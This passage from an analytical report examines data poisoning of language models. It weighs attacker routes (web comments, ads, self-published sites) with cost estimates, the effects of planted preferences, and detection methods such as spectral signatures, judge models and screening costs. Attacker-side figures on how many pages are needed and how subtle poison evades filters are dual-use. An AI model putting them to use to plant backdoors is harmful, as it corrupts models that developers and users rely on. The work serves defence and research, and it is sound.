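The row on accounts is based on an appendix to the paper, in which only about 23% of pages with comments had forms open to anyone. That share is uncertain because the appendix includes about twice as many pages with comments as the main text has pages in total.

The moderation row is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many such comments would stay up. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on private copies of WordPress, the most common comment system, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. They acknowledge that protections against bots, which a saved page doesn't reveal, could make the true number of open pages smaller. The estimate also leaves out the accounts and IP addresses that a real attacker would lose to blocking, and the possible legal trouble from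 leaving records on thousands of sites. It doesn't account for the chance that the crawler fails to revisit a page after the comment appears, because Graf and colleagues started from pages that Common Crawl had already saved.

The last row has the largest effect on the number of comments. The 250 documents in the training experiments of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain about 3% as much text. Matching the total would take 8,400 included comments, which means posting about 210,000. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of training steps containing some poison matters instead. If so, 250 short comments might still be enough, but their experiments didn't test documents this short. The survival rates also come from fluent questions and answers, and gibberish comments might survive less often. The two papers together therefore don't show that 6,300 posted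 comments can plant a backdoor.

### Why advertisements don't work

Anyone can pay to advertise on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined on 330,567 crawled pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that load advertisements.

They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some other crawlers do. Most advertising slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held frames whose contents the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page. Fewer than 6% of the slots contained readable text, and none of it came from an advertiser. It consisted of stray pieces of code and topic links that Google inserts when it has no advertisement to show. However much an attacker spent on these advertisements, *p* would be practically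 zero. Graf and colleagues did not examine sponsored articles, which a publisher approves individually. Those would appear in the page's text but would be hard to buy in large numbers without attracting attention.

### Publishing pages of one's own

An attacker can also publish whole pages and wait for a crawler. Zhang and colleagues came closest to observing *p* directly for this route in their study of crawler traps. They found eight public websites that, according to posts on Reddit, served generated text to crawlers. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them and none of the generated text from the other five. One of those five blocked AI crawlers, and another returned only "too many requests" messages.

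Text captured by Common Crawl must still pass a dataset's filters to reach a training corpus. FineWeb uses crawls up to June 2025, and by then Common Crawl had captured generated text from only one of the three sites, an endless maze of linked pages. Zhang and colleagues searched two of the relevant crawls, which held 36 of the maze's pages, and found one of those pages in FineWeb. That is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% they had predicted by running archived maze pages through a rebuilt version of FineWeb's filters. A single page is weak evidence for a rate, but the match suggests that such simulations are realistic.

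If 3% of captured pages end up in the corpus, an attacker would need about 8,300 captured pages to plant 250. The maze yielded 495 distinct pages in the first half of 2026, so this would take about 17 such sites over six months. But the maze's owner designed it to waste crawlers' time, and an attacker who designed pages to pass the filters could do much better. When Zhang and colleagues varied the layout and punctuation of similar pages, the share that survived FineWeb's filters ranged from zero to 92%. If a crawler captured pages of the most successful kind as often as it captured the maze's pages, one site would be enough.

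None of those pages passed the filters of DCLM, another public dataset. Filters also differ greatly in how many ordinary web pages they keep. Of the raw Common Crawl pages that Zhang and colleagues sampled, 15.3% passed the filters of C4, an older public dataset, 8.7% passed FineWeb's and only 0.2% passed DCLM's. Graf and colleagues tested their comments on a single set of filters, so their *p* of 0.13% could be several times too high or too low for another developer.

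Large commercial developers mostly keep their filters secret, and their crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl's, so nobody outside these companies can say what *p* is for them. Secrecy also raises the attacker's costs, because an attacker who can't test pages against the real filters has to publish more pages. The attacker may also never learn how many got in.

### What planted comments did to models

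Graf and colleagues also trained models to see how planted comments in the corpus would affect them. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of Dolma 3 web text per parameter. For each run, they added repeated copies of 40 handwritten questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The copies made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They then used clean data to tune each model to follow instructions.

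To test for a planted preference, they took 20 questions and answers that had not been in the training data. For each, they compared how probable the model found the answer that favoured the attacker's company and the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. These are the increases over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over three pairs of companies:

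| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The poison clearly worked before instruction tuning, even when it made up only one token in 100,000. Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its planted preference and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test questions per pair of companies, the remaining two or three points could easily be noise. Comments without "question" and "answer" labels, which would be the hardest to spot in a corpus, left no measurable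 preference in the largest model after tuning.

Part of the drop may come from the test, because Graf and colleagues tested the untuned models in the same format as the poison but the tuned models in a chat format. Some of the preference may therefore have survived undetected. The result also conflicts with that of Hu and colleagues, whose file-path backdoor survived post-training and was strongest in their largest model. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary instruction data changes how a model answers any question, including questions about two companies, but rarely affects a behaviour that needs a particular trigger.

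In the table, the effect of 0.001% poison before tuning grew from 3 to 11 points as models got larger. The corpus grew with the model, so the same share meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. Either the larger model or the larger number of poisoned examples could explain the increase.

Those 520,000 tokens equal roughly 10,000 comments. If 4% of posted comments reach the corpus (*p* = 4%), an attacker would have to post about 260,000 to get that many in. After tuning, the model's preference had moved by only 2.3 points.

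## Experiments on finding poisoned examples in the data

Some poisoned examples will get past the crawler and the quality filters, but a developer can still look for them before training. A detector's recall, *r*, is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of clean examples it flags. Judging a detector takes both numbers, since one that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

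### Filters that check the text

The simplest filter applies a list of rules, such as deleting any page that contains a certain phrase. It costs almost nothing to run, but it catches only the patterns its author thought to include.

Defenders need less foresight to use a word-frequency filter. It compares word counts in the suspect data with those in a reference dataset, and flags examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect data. A perplexity filter uses a small language model to score how improbable each text is, and flags the most improbable ones. The gibberish on a SUDO page should get a very high score, but so would plenty of legitimate text, such as parts lists, log files, and bad translations. The filter would probably miss the fluent prose that Hu and colleagues planted.

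A developer can also have a large language model judge each example. This is the only filter here that can respond to what a text means, but it is also the most expensive to run.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a word-frequency filter and a judge model, GPT-5.1-mini, on fine-tuning data, each in two versions. In the basic version, the defender was looking for poison but knew nothing about the attack. The judge first read 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then removed any data that matched them. In the informed version, the defender had help that no real defender could expect. The word filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and the judge received a full description of the attack, including its target.

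Draganov and colleagues first tried the basic filters on a standard backdoor dataset in which every poisoned example contains an odd invented word. Both filters found all the poisoned examples. The word filter flagged no clean examples, while the judge flagged 6% of them, but according to the researchers these had objectionable content anyway.

They then tried a subtler kind of poison. It makes a model fond of a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, although each example looks like an ordinary short answer. These are the shares of examples that each filter flagged:

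| Data | Word filter, basic | Word filter, informed | Judge, basic | Judge, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison with an odd word | 100% | not reported | 100% | not reported |
| Subtle poison, four subjects | 4.1–5.1% | 4.3–5.4% | 0.1–1.2% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean data | 3.6% | not reported | 7.8% | not reported |

The basic judge flagged clean data more often than subtle poison, so picking at random would have worked better. Even the informed judge never found more than 5.8% of the poison. Removing the examples it flagged barely helped. GPT-4.1, trained on the remaining pro-UK data, named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers to questions about its favourites. When the researchers instead removed a random tenth of the data, the figure was 50%.

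Draganov and colleagues also tested the informed judge on a dataset about Israeli dishes from an earlier study of hidden triggers. It found every poisoned example with no false positives, while the informed word filter found none. In another test, they mixed 1,035 examples that carried a coded message with 1,035 ordinary ones. A stronger judge, GPT-5, separated them perfectly when given the codebook. A judge can evidently find poison when the text contains something that a description of the attack helps it recognise.

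But this subtle poison has a drawback for the attacker, because its effect depended on the share of poisoned examples in the dataset and not on their number. In the main tests every example was poisoned. When the researchers varied the mixture, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors, which needed a nearly fixed number of examples. The poison in *Phantom Transfer* is therefore a realistic threat from a contractor who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset, but much less so from someone who leaves comments on web pages.

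In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested detection with a much smaller share of poison. They added 100 poisoned conversations to 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. The poison makes the model more likely to repeat training questions from other contributors, rather than planting a backdoor. They tried a language-model judge and three anomaly detectors, which learn from the data what normal text looks like and flag the exceptions. They gave the anomaly detectors an advantage by setting them to flag 2% of the examples, about the true share of poison.

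The best result came from a detector run only on the responses. It found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.3%. Most of the other combinations found nothing. The judge found 4.1%, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly less than in a random selection. Another detector's 40% recall on the instructions alone is misleading because Furukawa and Oprea had first removed duplicate texts, and the reported rates are consistent with the detector finding two of only five distinct poisoned instructions.

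Furukawa and Oprea's judge checked for problems such as irrelevant answers, unsafe content and breaches of privacy. The poisoned conversations were sensible questions and answers about mathematics, so the judge had little to flag. A judge given a description of this attack might have done better, but they did not test one.

### Detectors that use a trained model

Other detectors examine how a model represents a text or image instead of the text or image itself. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer. If the model has learned a backdoor, these numbers often differ between poisoned and clean inputs, because the trigger alone is enough to determine the answer. Since this method needs a model that has learned the backdoor, the defender must first train one on the suspect data.

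Activation clustering sorts the representations of all examples with one label into two groups by similarity and flags the smaller group. It works if the poison forms its own group. Otherwise, the smaller group may be a natural subdivision of the clean data, such as cats photographed indoors.

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a method that gives each example a score:

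1. Train a model on the suspect data and record its representation of every example.
2. Take the examples with one label and subtract their average representation from each.
3. Find the direction in which the resulting representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and delete those with the highest scores.

The defender repeats steps 2 to 4 for every label and then trains a new model on the remaining examples. The number deleted is usually 1.5 times the defender's guess of how many are poisoned.

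In Tran, Li and Madry's tests on image classifiers, this method removed many of the poisoned examples and often all of them. The retrained models misclassified images with the trigger at a rate within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer remained concerned that nobody had checked whether unusual but harmless examples would cause the method to make mistakes.

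Searching one label at a time helps the defender a great deal. An attacker who wants every triggered image classified as a truck usually puts all the poison under the label "truck". In a dataset of 50,000 images with ten equal classes, 150 poisoned images are 0.3% of the whole but about 3% of the trucks. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes this label-by-label search for models that classify program code. A pretraining corpus has no such labels under which the poisoned examples would be grouped.

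### Why a smaller share weakens the signal

The share of poison matters because step 3 can only find a direction to which the poison contributes enough variance. Let *s* be the poisoned share of the examples under one label, and *d* the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. Suppose also that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, so that σ is the largest standard deviation within a group. Along the line between the two averages, the gap itself adds some variance:

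added variance = *s*(1 − *s*)*d*²

If 5% of the examples are poisoned and the averages of the clean and poisoned examples are 11σ apart, the gap adds about 5.7σ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. The clean examples alone have a variance of at most σ² in any direction, so the direction of greatest variance runs almost exactly from the clean average to the poisoned one. The poisoned examples then get the highest scores.

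A sufficient condition from Tran, Li and Madry puts a number on the distance required:

*d*² ≥ 6σ²/*s*

For small shares of poison, 6 is enough. Roughly one of the six units covers the error in the direction that step 3 finds, and the other five leave a gap of about 2.2σ/√*s* between the averages of the poisoned and clean examples along that direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share *s* of either group can be further than σ/√*s* from its average. Some cut-off therefore misses at most a share *s* of the poison and wrongly flags at most a share *s* of the clean examples. With 5% poison, this guarantees a recall of at least 95% and a false-positive rate of at most 5%. About half of what the defender deletes could still be clean, because there are 19 clean examples for every poisoned one.

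As the share falls, the required distance grows quickly:

| Poisoned share | Required distance, in standard deviations (σ) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11 |
| 1% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 77 |
| One in a million | 2,450 |
| 250 in 97 billion | 48,000 |

If the poison count stays fixed while the corpus grows, the required distance rises with the square root of the corpus size. In a corpus 100 times as large, the poison must be ten times as far away. Planting the same 250 documents costs the attacker about the same in either corpus, but they add less to the variance the defender measures in the larger one. If the poison from the example above, 11σ away, made up only one example in a million, it would add 0.00012σ² to the variance. Step 3 would then almost certainly pick out some ordinary difference between clean examples, such as language or subject.

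The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so poison closer than 2,450σ may still be detectable. The proof allows for almost any shape of data, and better-behaved data could need a smaller gap. But if clean examples hardly differ from one another along the line towards the poison, the poison has to add about σ² of variance to make that line the main direction. When one example in a million is poisoned, this takes a distance of at least about 1,000σ.

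A defender could avoid the problem by dividing the corpus into small groups. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into one group of 25,000, they would make up 1% of it, and a distance of 24σ would be enough. This works only if the grouping happens to put the poisoned documents together. Grouping by website might catch an attacker who publishes everything on one site, but not one who scatters comments over thousands of sites.

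### Results on image benchmarks

Detection can also fail when a large share of the data is poisoned, because the method depends on how far apart the model's representations of poisoned and clean images are. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on a class of about 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which class to examine and set the detector to flag 135 images. For most of the class pairs they tried, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the detector found almost half of the poisoned images. The representations of poisoned and clean images were hardly separated.

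Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, made a much broader comparison. They ran their own detector and twelve others against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and made sure that every attack worked more than 90% of the time. These are some of the results for the two methods described above:

| Attack and dataset | Spectral signatures, recall | Spectral signatures, false positives | Activation clustering, recall | Activation clustering, false positives |
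|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible pattern, wrong label), equal classes | 93.1% | 5.6% | 97.8% | 2.8% |
| WaNet (less visible, geometric trigger), equal classes | 59.6% | 8.8% | 23.1% | 10.6% |
| Narcissus (correct labels), equal classes | 12.1% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 26.7% |
| BadNets, one class 200 times as large as the others | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both methods did well against BadNets, one of the oldest attacks, and very badly against Narcissus, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label. Against Narcissus, activation clustering flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones. Other detectors did badly against different attacks. ASSET, for example, found 92.1% of the Narcissus images with 4.3% false positives, but only 52.9% of the images from another attack that also keeps the labels correct. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used therefore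 can't tell which detector will work.

The last row comes closest to testing the effect of dilution. The attacker takes images from the small classes and relabels them as the large one. Lin and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 0.3% in several of their tests. If they used it here too, the poison made up about 3% of the target class when the classes were equal, but only about 0.3% when one class was 200 times as large. Detection of the same attack fell sharply when the classes were unequal. They attribute this partly to the very small number of poisoned examples, as the variance argument would suggest. But a lopsided dataset also distorts the model in other ways, and only 25 images would remain in each small class.

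### The value of trusted examples

A detector that learns what normal data looks like from a suspect dataset learns partly from any poison in it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, 2017) analyses this problem for a defender who deletes every point too far from the centre of its class. If the defender knows the centre of the clean data, the attacker has to keep the poisoned points close to it. But if the defender has to estimate the centre from the poisoned data, the poison shifts the estimate towards the poisoned points, and points that should have been deleted fall within the permitted distance.

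Lin and colleagues' detector uses 100 images known to be clean. It trains a model on the suspect data, then adds random noise to each image three times and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger usually keeps working through the noise, so the predictions for poisoned images change less. The detector flags any image whose predictions change less than those of about 95% of the clean images.

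When the classes were the same size, this method found between 89% and 98.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack. When one class was 200 times as large as the others, its recall was between 41.5% and 83.3%, still far better than either method in the table. Using 1,000 trusted images instead of 100 hardly changed its recall.

The paper proves an upper limit of about 6% on the false-positive rate for these settings, but with equal classes the measured rate was higher for most of the ten attacks and reached 19.6% for Narcissus. The proof assumes that clean training images and trusted images behave alike. They may not, because a model tends to be more certain about images it has trained on, and its predictions for them are probably steadier whether or not they are poisoned.

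The detector also works only after the model has learned the backdoor. With equal classes, recall against BadNets rose from 88.1% after 20 passes through the data to 98.5% after 100. A developer who used this approach for pretraining would have to train one model to find the poisoned examples and another on the cleaned corpus.

Trusted data is hard to obtain, partly because people often fail to recognise poisoned examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had small alterations and correct labels. The cited work also found that five detectors that rely on a trusted set failed even when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of them perform worse than random selection.

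Han and colleagues use a very small trusted set that includes examples of the poison. In their main tests, the defender has 20 images verified as clean, two from each class, and two verified as poisoned. A separate model, trained on other photographs, measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22. The detector removes an image if the verified images most similar to it are mostly poisoned.

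The test used CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, which contain no trigger and make the trained model misclassify one particular picture. In every setting, the detector found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total. Of these, 35% to 51% were clean, or about 0.5% to 1% of all the clean images in the dataset. Training the separate model took about half an hour on one GPU, and checking all 50,000 images took four minutes.

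When the trusted set of verified clean images came from random classes instead of containing two from each, the detector removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, several times as many as before. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 images in 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. Removing those still reduced the attack's success from 30% to 10%, which suggests that a defender doesn't always have to find all the poison. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector reduced attack success from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

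In one of Han and colleagues' backdoor tests, activation clustering reduced the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 91% to 4%, although Lin and colleagues report that it finds only 9.3% of Narcissus images in the same dataset. Han and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the target class. If Lin and colleagues poisoned a different share, that could explain part of the discrepancy. Han and colleagues' model also lost five percentage points of accuracy after clustering, so the method probably discarded a lot of clean data too. A published recall figure describes how a method performed in one particular experimental set-up.

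The main difficulty with SAGE outside the laboratory is finding the first two poisoned examples. In a dataset with 1% poison, an inspector who recognized every poisoned image would find two after checking about 200 at random. With 250 poisoned documents among Beam's 97 billion, the same inspector would need to check nearly 800 million. The method is more useful after an incident, when an investigator has already traced some of the poison and wants to find the rest. It also assumes that the rest resembles the known examples. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the poison more varied, though this might weaken its effect. They did not test this, or what happens when the verified set contains a mistake.

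Having data known to be clean doesn't help if the detector measures the wrong thing. In *Phantom Transfer*, the informed word filter could compare the dataset with a clean copy, but it still flagged at most 5.4% of the subtle poison. Draganov and colleagues also trained a small language model on known samples of clean data and of the poison for each of the four subjects. The model assigned samples to the right one of these five groups about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Three of the four attacks still worked after they removed every sample the model didn't classify as clean.

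### How far the benchmarks are from a web corpus

All of these datasets are tiny next to a pretraining corpus, and they contain far more poison in proportion:

| Experiment | Size of dataset | Poisoned examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draganov and colleagues, main tests | up to 52,000 conversations | all | 100% |
| Furukawa and Oprea | 5,140 conversations | 100 | 1.9% |
| Han and colleagues, CIFAR-10 without a trigger | 50,000 images | 500 | 1% |
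| Han and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 images | 250 | 0.25% |
| 250 documents in a corpus like Beam's | 97 billion documents | 250 | 0.00000026% |

The smallest poisoned share in the detection experiments is about a million times the share in the last row. The published recall figures for spectral signatures and activation clustering therefore probably don't apply to pretraining, because both methods need the poison to be a noticeable part of some group. A judge or a rule checks each document separately, so its recall should stay the same if someone adds a billion clean pages, although the number of false alarms would grow.

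The benchmarks resemble post-training much more than pretraining. Post-training datasets often have thousands of examples and may come from outside contributors, so a 2% share of poison is plausible. They are also small enough for a developer to have a strong language model judge every conversation. The results of Furukawa and Oprea are therefore more worrying for post-training than for pretraining, because their best detector missed most of the poison under fairly realistic conditions.

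None of these experiments tried to find a few hundred poisoned documents hidden in a pretraining corpus, as a developer would have to do with the SUDO pages. Those pages may well be easy to catch because they contain long stretches of gibberish, though their trigger word alone would be a much weaker clue. An invented word stands out in a fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand examples, but a web crawl contains a vast number of product codes, user names and misspellings that appear on only a few hundred pages.

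## How the cost of detection grows with the size of the corpus

To estimate the cost of searching a pretraining corpus for pages like the SUDO page, we can use the largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the 260 billion tokens for their 13-billion-parameter model. We assume that it consists of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of them are poisoned, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor, about one document in a million is poisoned. The assumed length is close to that of real web documents. The 410 million that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used to pretrain models in *Deep Ignorance* averaged about 1,200 tokens.

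### Reading a random sample

A developer who only wants to know whether the corpus contains poison could have people read random documents until they find some. With *N* documents in the corpus and *k* of them poisoned, each draw misses with probability 1 − *k*/*N*. The chance that *m* draws all miss is then about e^(−*mk*/*N*). For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, this has to fall to 5%, which takes the following number of draws:

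*m* ≈ 3*N*/*k*

(The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) In the example, this comes to 3.1 million documents. If each document takes a minute to read, that is 52,000 hours, or a year's work for about 26 people. Finding all 250 would require reading the whole corpus, which would take 4.3 million hours.

Both figures assume that the readers recognise every poisoned document on sight. That is reasonable for a page of gibberish but much less so for the prose that Hu and colleagues planted. One of their documents is a programmer's note about a routine fix that mentions a command to install something from a web address. A reader who spends a minute on the note could easily miss that it is poisoned.

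The sample has to grow with the corpus because the poison count stays fixed. If poison made up 0.1% of the documents, as researchers used to assume, a sample of 3,000 documents would be enough for a corpus of any size, and reading them would take 50 hours. When the count stays at 250 poisoned documents, a corpus ten times as large needs a sample ten times as large.

An attacker who needs more poison is therefore easier to catch. Hu and colleagues' agentic backdoor worked well with about 500,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. If the clean documents have 1,000 tokens each, about one document in 200 is poisoned, and a sample of 600, which takes ten hours to read, would probably include one. Even their very weak version, with 2,500 poisoned documents, would need a sample of only 120,000, or 2,000 hours of reading. If a developer sampled its data this thoroughly and recognised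 the poisoned documents, attackers could use only the simplest backdoors without being caught.

Post-training data is small enough to read in full, so detection is limited by whether the reader recognises the poison. Suppose that 90 of 10,000 training conversations are poisoned, about the most that Souly and colleagues needed to teach GPT-3.5 to switch language. A random sample of 330 has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned conversation, and reading all 10,000 takes about 170 hours.

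### Screening every document by machine

Instead of sampling, a developer can run a classifier over the whole corpus. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Running a model over a text without training it takes about two. With *P* for the parameters of the model in training, *C* for those of the classifier and *D* for the number of tokens:

training compute = 6*PD*

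screening compute = 2*CD*

screening as a share of training = *C*/(3*P*)

A classifier with 1 billion parameters would therefore add 1/39, or about 2.6%, to the computation needed to train the 13-billion-parameter model. This share grows in proportion to the classifier's size, so a judge model with 39 billion parameters would use as much computation to read the corpus as the developer uses for training.

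Screening takes the same computation for every token, so its total cost grows in proportion to the corpus. Training costs grow faster if the developer keeps to the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The model then has *D*/20 parameters, and the training compute becomes

6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3*D*²

If the corpus is ten times as large, screening costs ten times as much but training costs a hundred times as much. These are the figures for a 1-billion-parameter classifier and 250 poisoned documents:

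| Corpus | Model size | Screening, operations | Training, operations | Screening share | Time to read a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | 13 billion | 5.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²² | 2.6% | 52,000 hours |
| 2.6 trillion tokens | 130 billion | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.26% | 520,000 hours |
| 26 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.026% | 5.2 million hours |

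If the same small classifier works at every scale, screening takes the smallest share of the largest developers' budgets, even though they have the most data to screen. That share stops falling with scale if a developer has to enlarge the classifier along with the model.

The share also stops falling when developers train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, as many do because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 per parameter. When only the corpus grows, training and screening compute both rise in proportion to *D*, and the share remains *C*/(3*P*). Screening 2.6 trillion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model would still take 2.6% as much compute as training, ten times the share in the table's second row.

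Repeating data has the opposite effect, because a document needs to be screened only once however often the model trains on it. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct, so screening only the distinct ones would cut the share by about 40%. A developer also has less text to screen if it waits until the corpus is otherwise finished. If Beam's 97 billion deduplicated documents averaged 1,000 tokens, they contained about seven times as much text as the finished corpus.

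Some detectors compare documents with one another, so the compute they need grows differently with corpus size. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for poison in collections of captioned images, partly by checking whether similar pictures have similar captions and whether the same phrase keeps turning up. Comparing every pair of documents in a text corpus would take *N*²/2 comparisons. If 1,000 numbers represent each document, that is about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations in the example, or 0.3% of training compute, plus the compute needed to produce the representations. Pairwise comparison and compute-optimal training both need compute that grows with the square of the corpus size, so the share would stay at about 0.3%. Approximate methods that compare each document only with its likely neighbours would need less compute.

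### What filtering has cost in practice

Existing web filters take very little compute. *FLUX* (2026) timed three sets of filters on one machine with 32 virtual processors. The DCLM and FineWeb filters took about 300 processor-hours per terabyte of input, and the paper's own took 47. At roughly four bytes per token, the corpus in the example is about one terabyte, so even the slower filters would finish in under ten hours on that machine. But these filters are designed to judge quality, so they would catch poison only by accident.

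*Deep Ignorance* is a better guide to the cost of finding one particular kind of document. O'Brien and colleagues used two steps to remove text that might help someone make a biological weapon. First, a program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which takes very little computation. They then passed documents with at least two of the terms, 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, to a small language model they had trained to recognise dangerous material.

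By their estimate, building and running the most thorough version of this pipeline took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About 70% of that went into building the filter, mainly into having a larger model write and label examples. A developer only has to do that part once, whatever the size of the corpus.

Filtering used more than 18% as much GPU time as training, far above the 2.6% estimated from arithmetic alone. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours. Training took about 15,600 GPU-hours. The difference may be because the GPUs were idle for part of the filtering run, for example while CPUs did the word search. Estimates that count only arithmetic may therefore be much too low for an unoptimised pipeline.

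Some methods of choosing training data need far more computation per document than a small classifier. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) describes language models with fewer than a billion parameters, whose developers estimated how much different training data influenced a model's performance. This took about 6,800 GPU-hours, or 15% of the total, and training took the other 38,600. They were looking for useful data, but a search for poison by the same method would presumably take about as much computation.

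The low cost in *Deep Ignorance* depended on knowing what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues drew their search terms from more than 24,000 scientific papers that an existing benchmark had marked as relevant. Because of those terms, they had to run the classifier on less than a tenth of the corpus. A developer looking for unknown poison has no such examples or terms, so it would have to run the classifier on the whole corpus without knowing what to train it on.

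A large model could provide the labels if it could recognise the poison. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) used this approach to sort a web corpus of 24 trillion tokens by subject and other properties. A model with 32 billion parameters labelled 104.6 million documents, and a model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained to reproduce its labels. Training the small model on 82 billion tokens of these examples gave no better agreement than training it on 12 billion, so fewer labels would have been enough. However, the small model can't learn from these labels to recognise poison that the large one misses, and large judge models missed most of the subtle poison in the detection experiments.

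### False alarms

Suppose a developer has a detector that finds every poisoned document, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Applied to 260 million documents, it flags about 260,000 clean ones along with the 250 poisoned ones, so more than 99.9% of its alarms are false. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) warns of the same effect in a related setting, where an attacker plants documents in a collection that a model searches to answer questions. If attacks are rare, false alarms outnumber real ones unless the false-positive rate is extremely low.

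For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in a million. This limit gets stricter as the corpus grows. With ten times as many clean documents and the same 250 poisoned ones, it would be about one in ten million.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is therefore far too high for the detector to identify poisoned documents automatically, but it would still make a human search much shorter. About one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned, compared with one in a million in the whole corpus. Reading about 3,100 flagged documents would give a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. That would take 52 hours, compared with 52,000 without the detector, and reading every flagged document would take about 4,300 hours. These savings depend on high recall, because a detector that flagged poisoned and clean documents equally often would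 save no time.

A developer that only wants to keep poison out of the model can delete all the flagged documents without reading them, which removes 0.1% of its data. Developers already discard far more than that. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimated that a training run of 10²³ operations, about five times the size of the one in the example, gets the best results from keeping the top 10% of one existing dataset or the top 30% of another. The best share to keep rises with the size of the run, so losing the flagged documents would hurt larger developers somewhat more.

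O'Brien and colleagues also tested a stricter filter that deleted every document containing at least two of their search terms, without a second check. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and a similar share of the data for a later training stage. They repeated a little of the remaining data to keep the amount of training the same. The average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

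Deleting this much could still do harm, because wrongly flagged documents usually have something in common. A filter for odd strings might remove a large part of the log files and product catalogues, which would make the model worse at handling them. But for prevention, a developer can generally accept a fairly high false-positive rate in exchange for better recall.

Li and colleagues made roughly that trade. Across 19 attacks, their detector removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, without needing to know the attack or the amount of poison. At those rates, a developer with the corpus in the example would lose 14 million clean documents and keep only four poisoned ones. But the method relies on poisoned examples having enough in common to stand out from the rest of the data, and nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents among 260 million would stand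 out. The detector also deleted examples from collections that contained no poison.

Preventing a backdoor doesn't require finding every poisoned document either. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents never produced the backdoor, so removing 150 of the 250 planted documents would probably have been enough. This works only if the attacker plants no more documents than the backdoor needs, and an attacker who expects a filter would plant more.

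### How many more pages the attacker needs

If a filter removes a share *r* of the poison, the attacker can make up for it by planting more:

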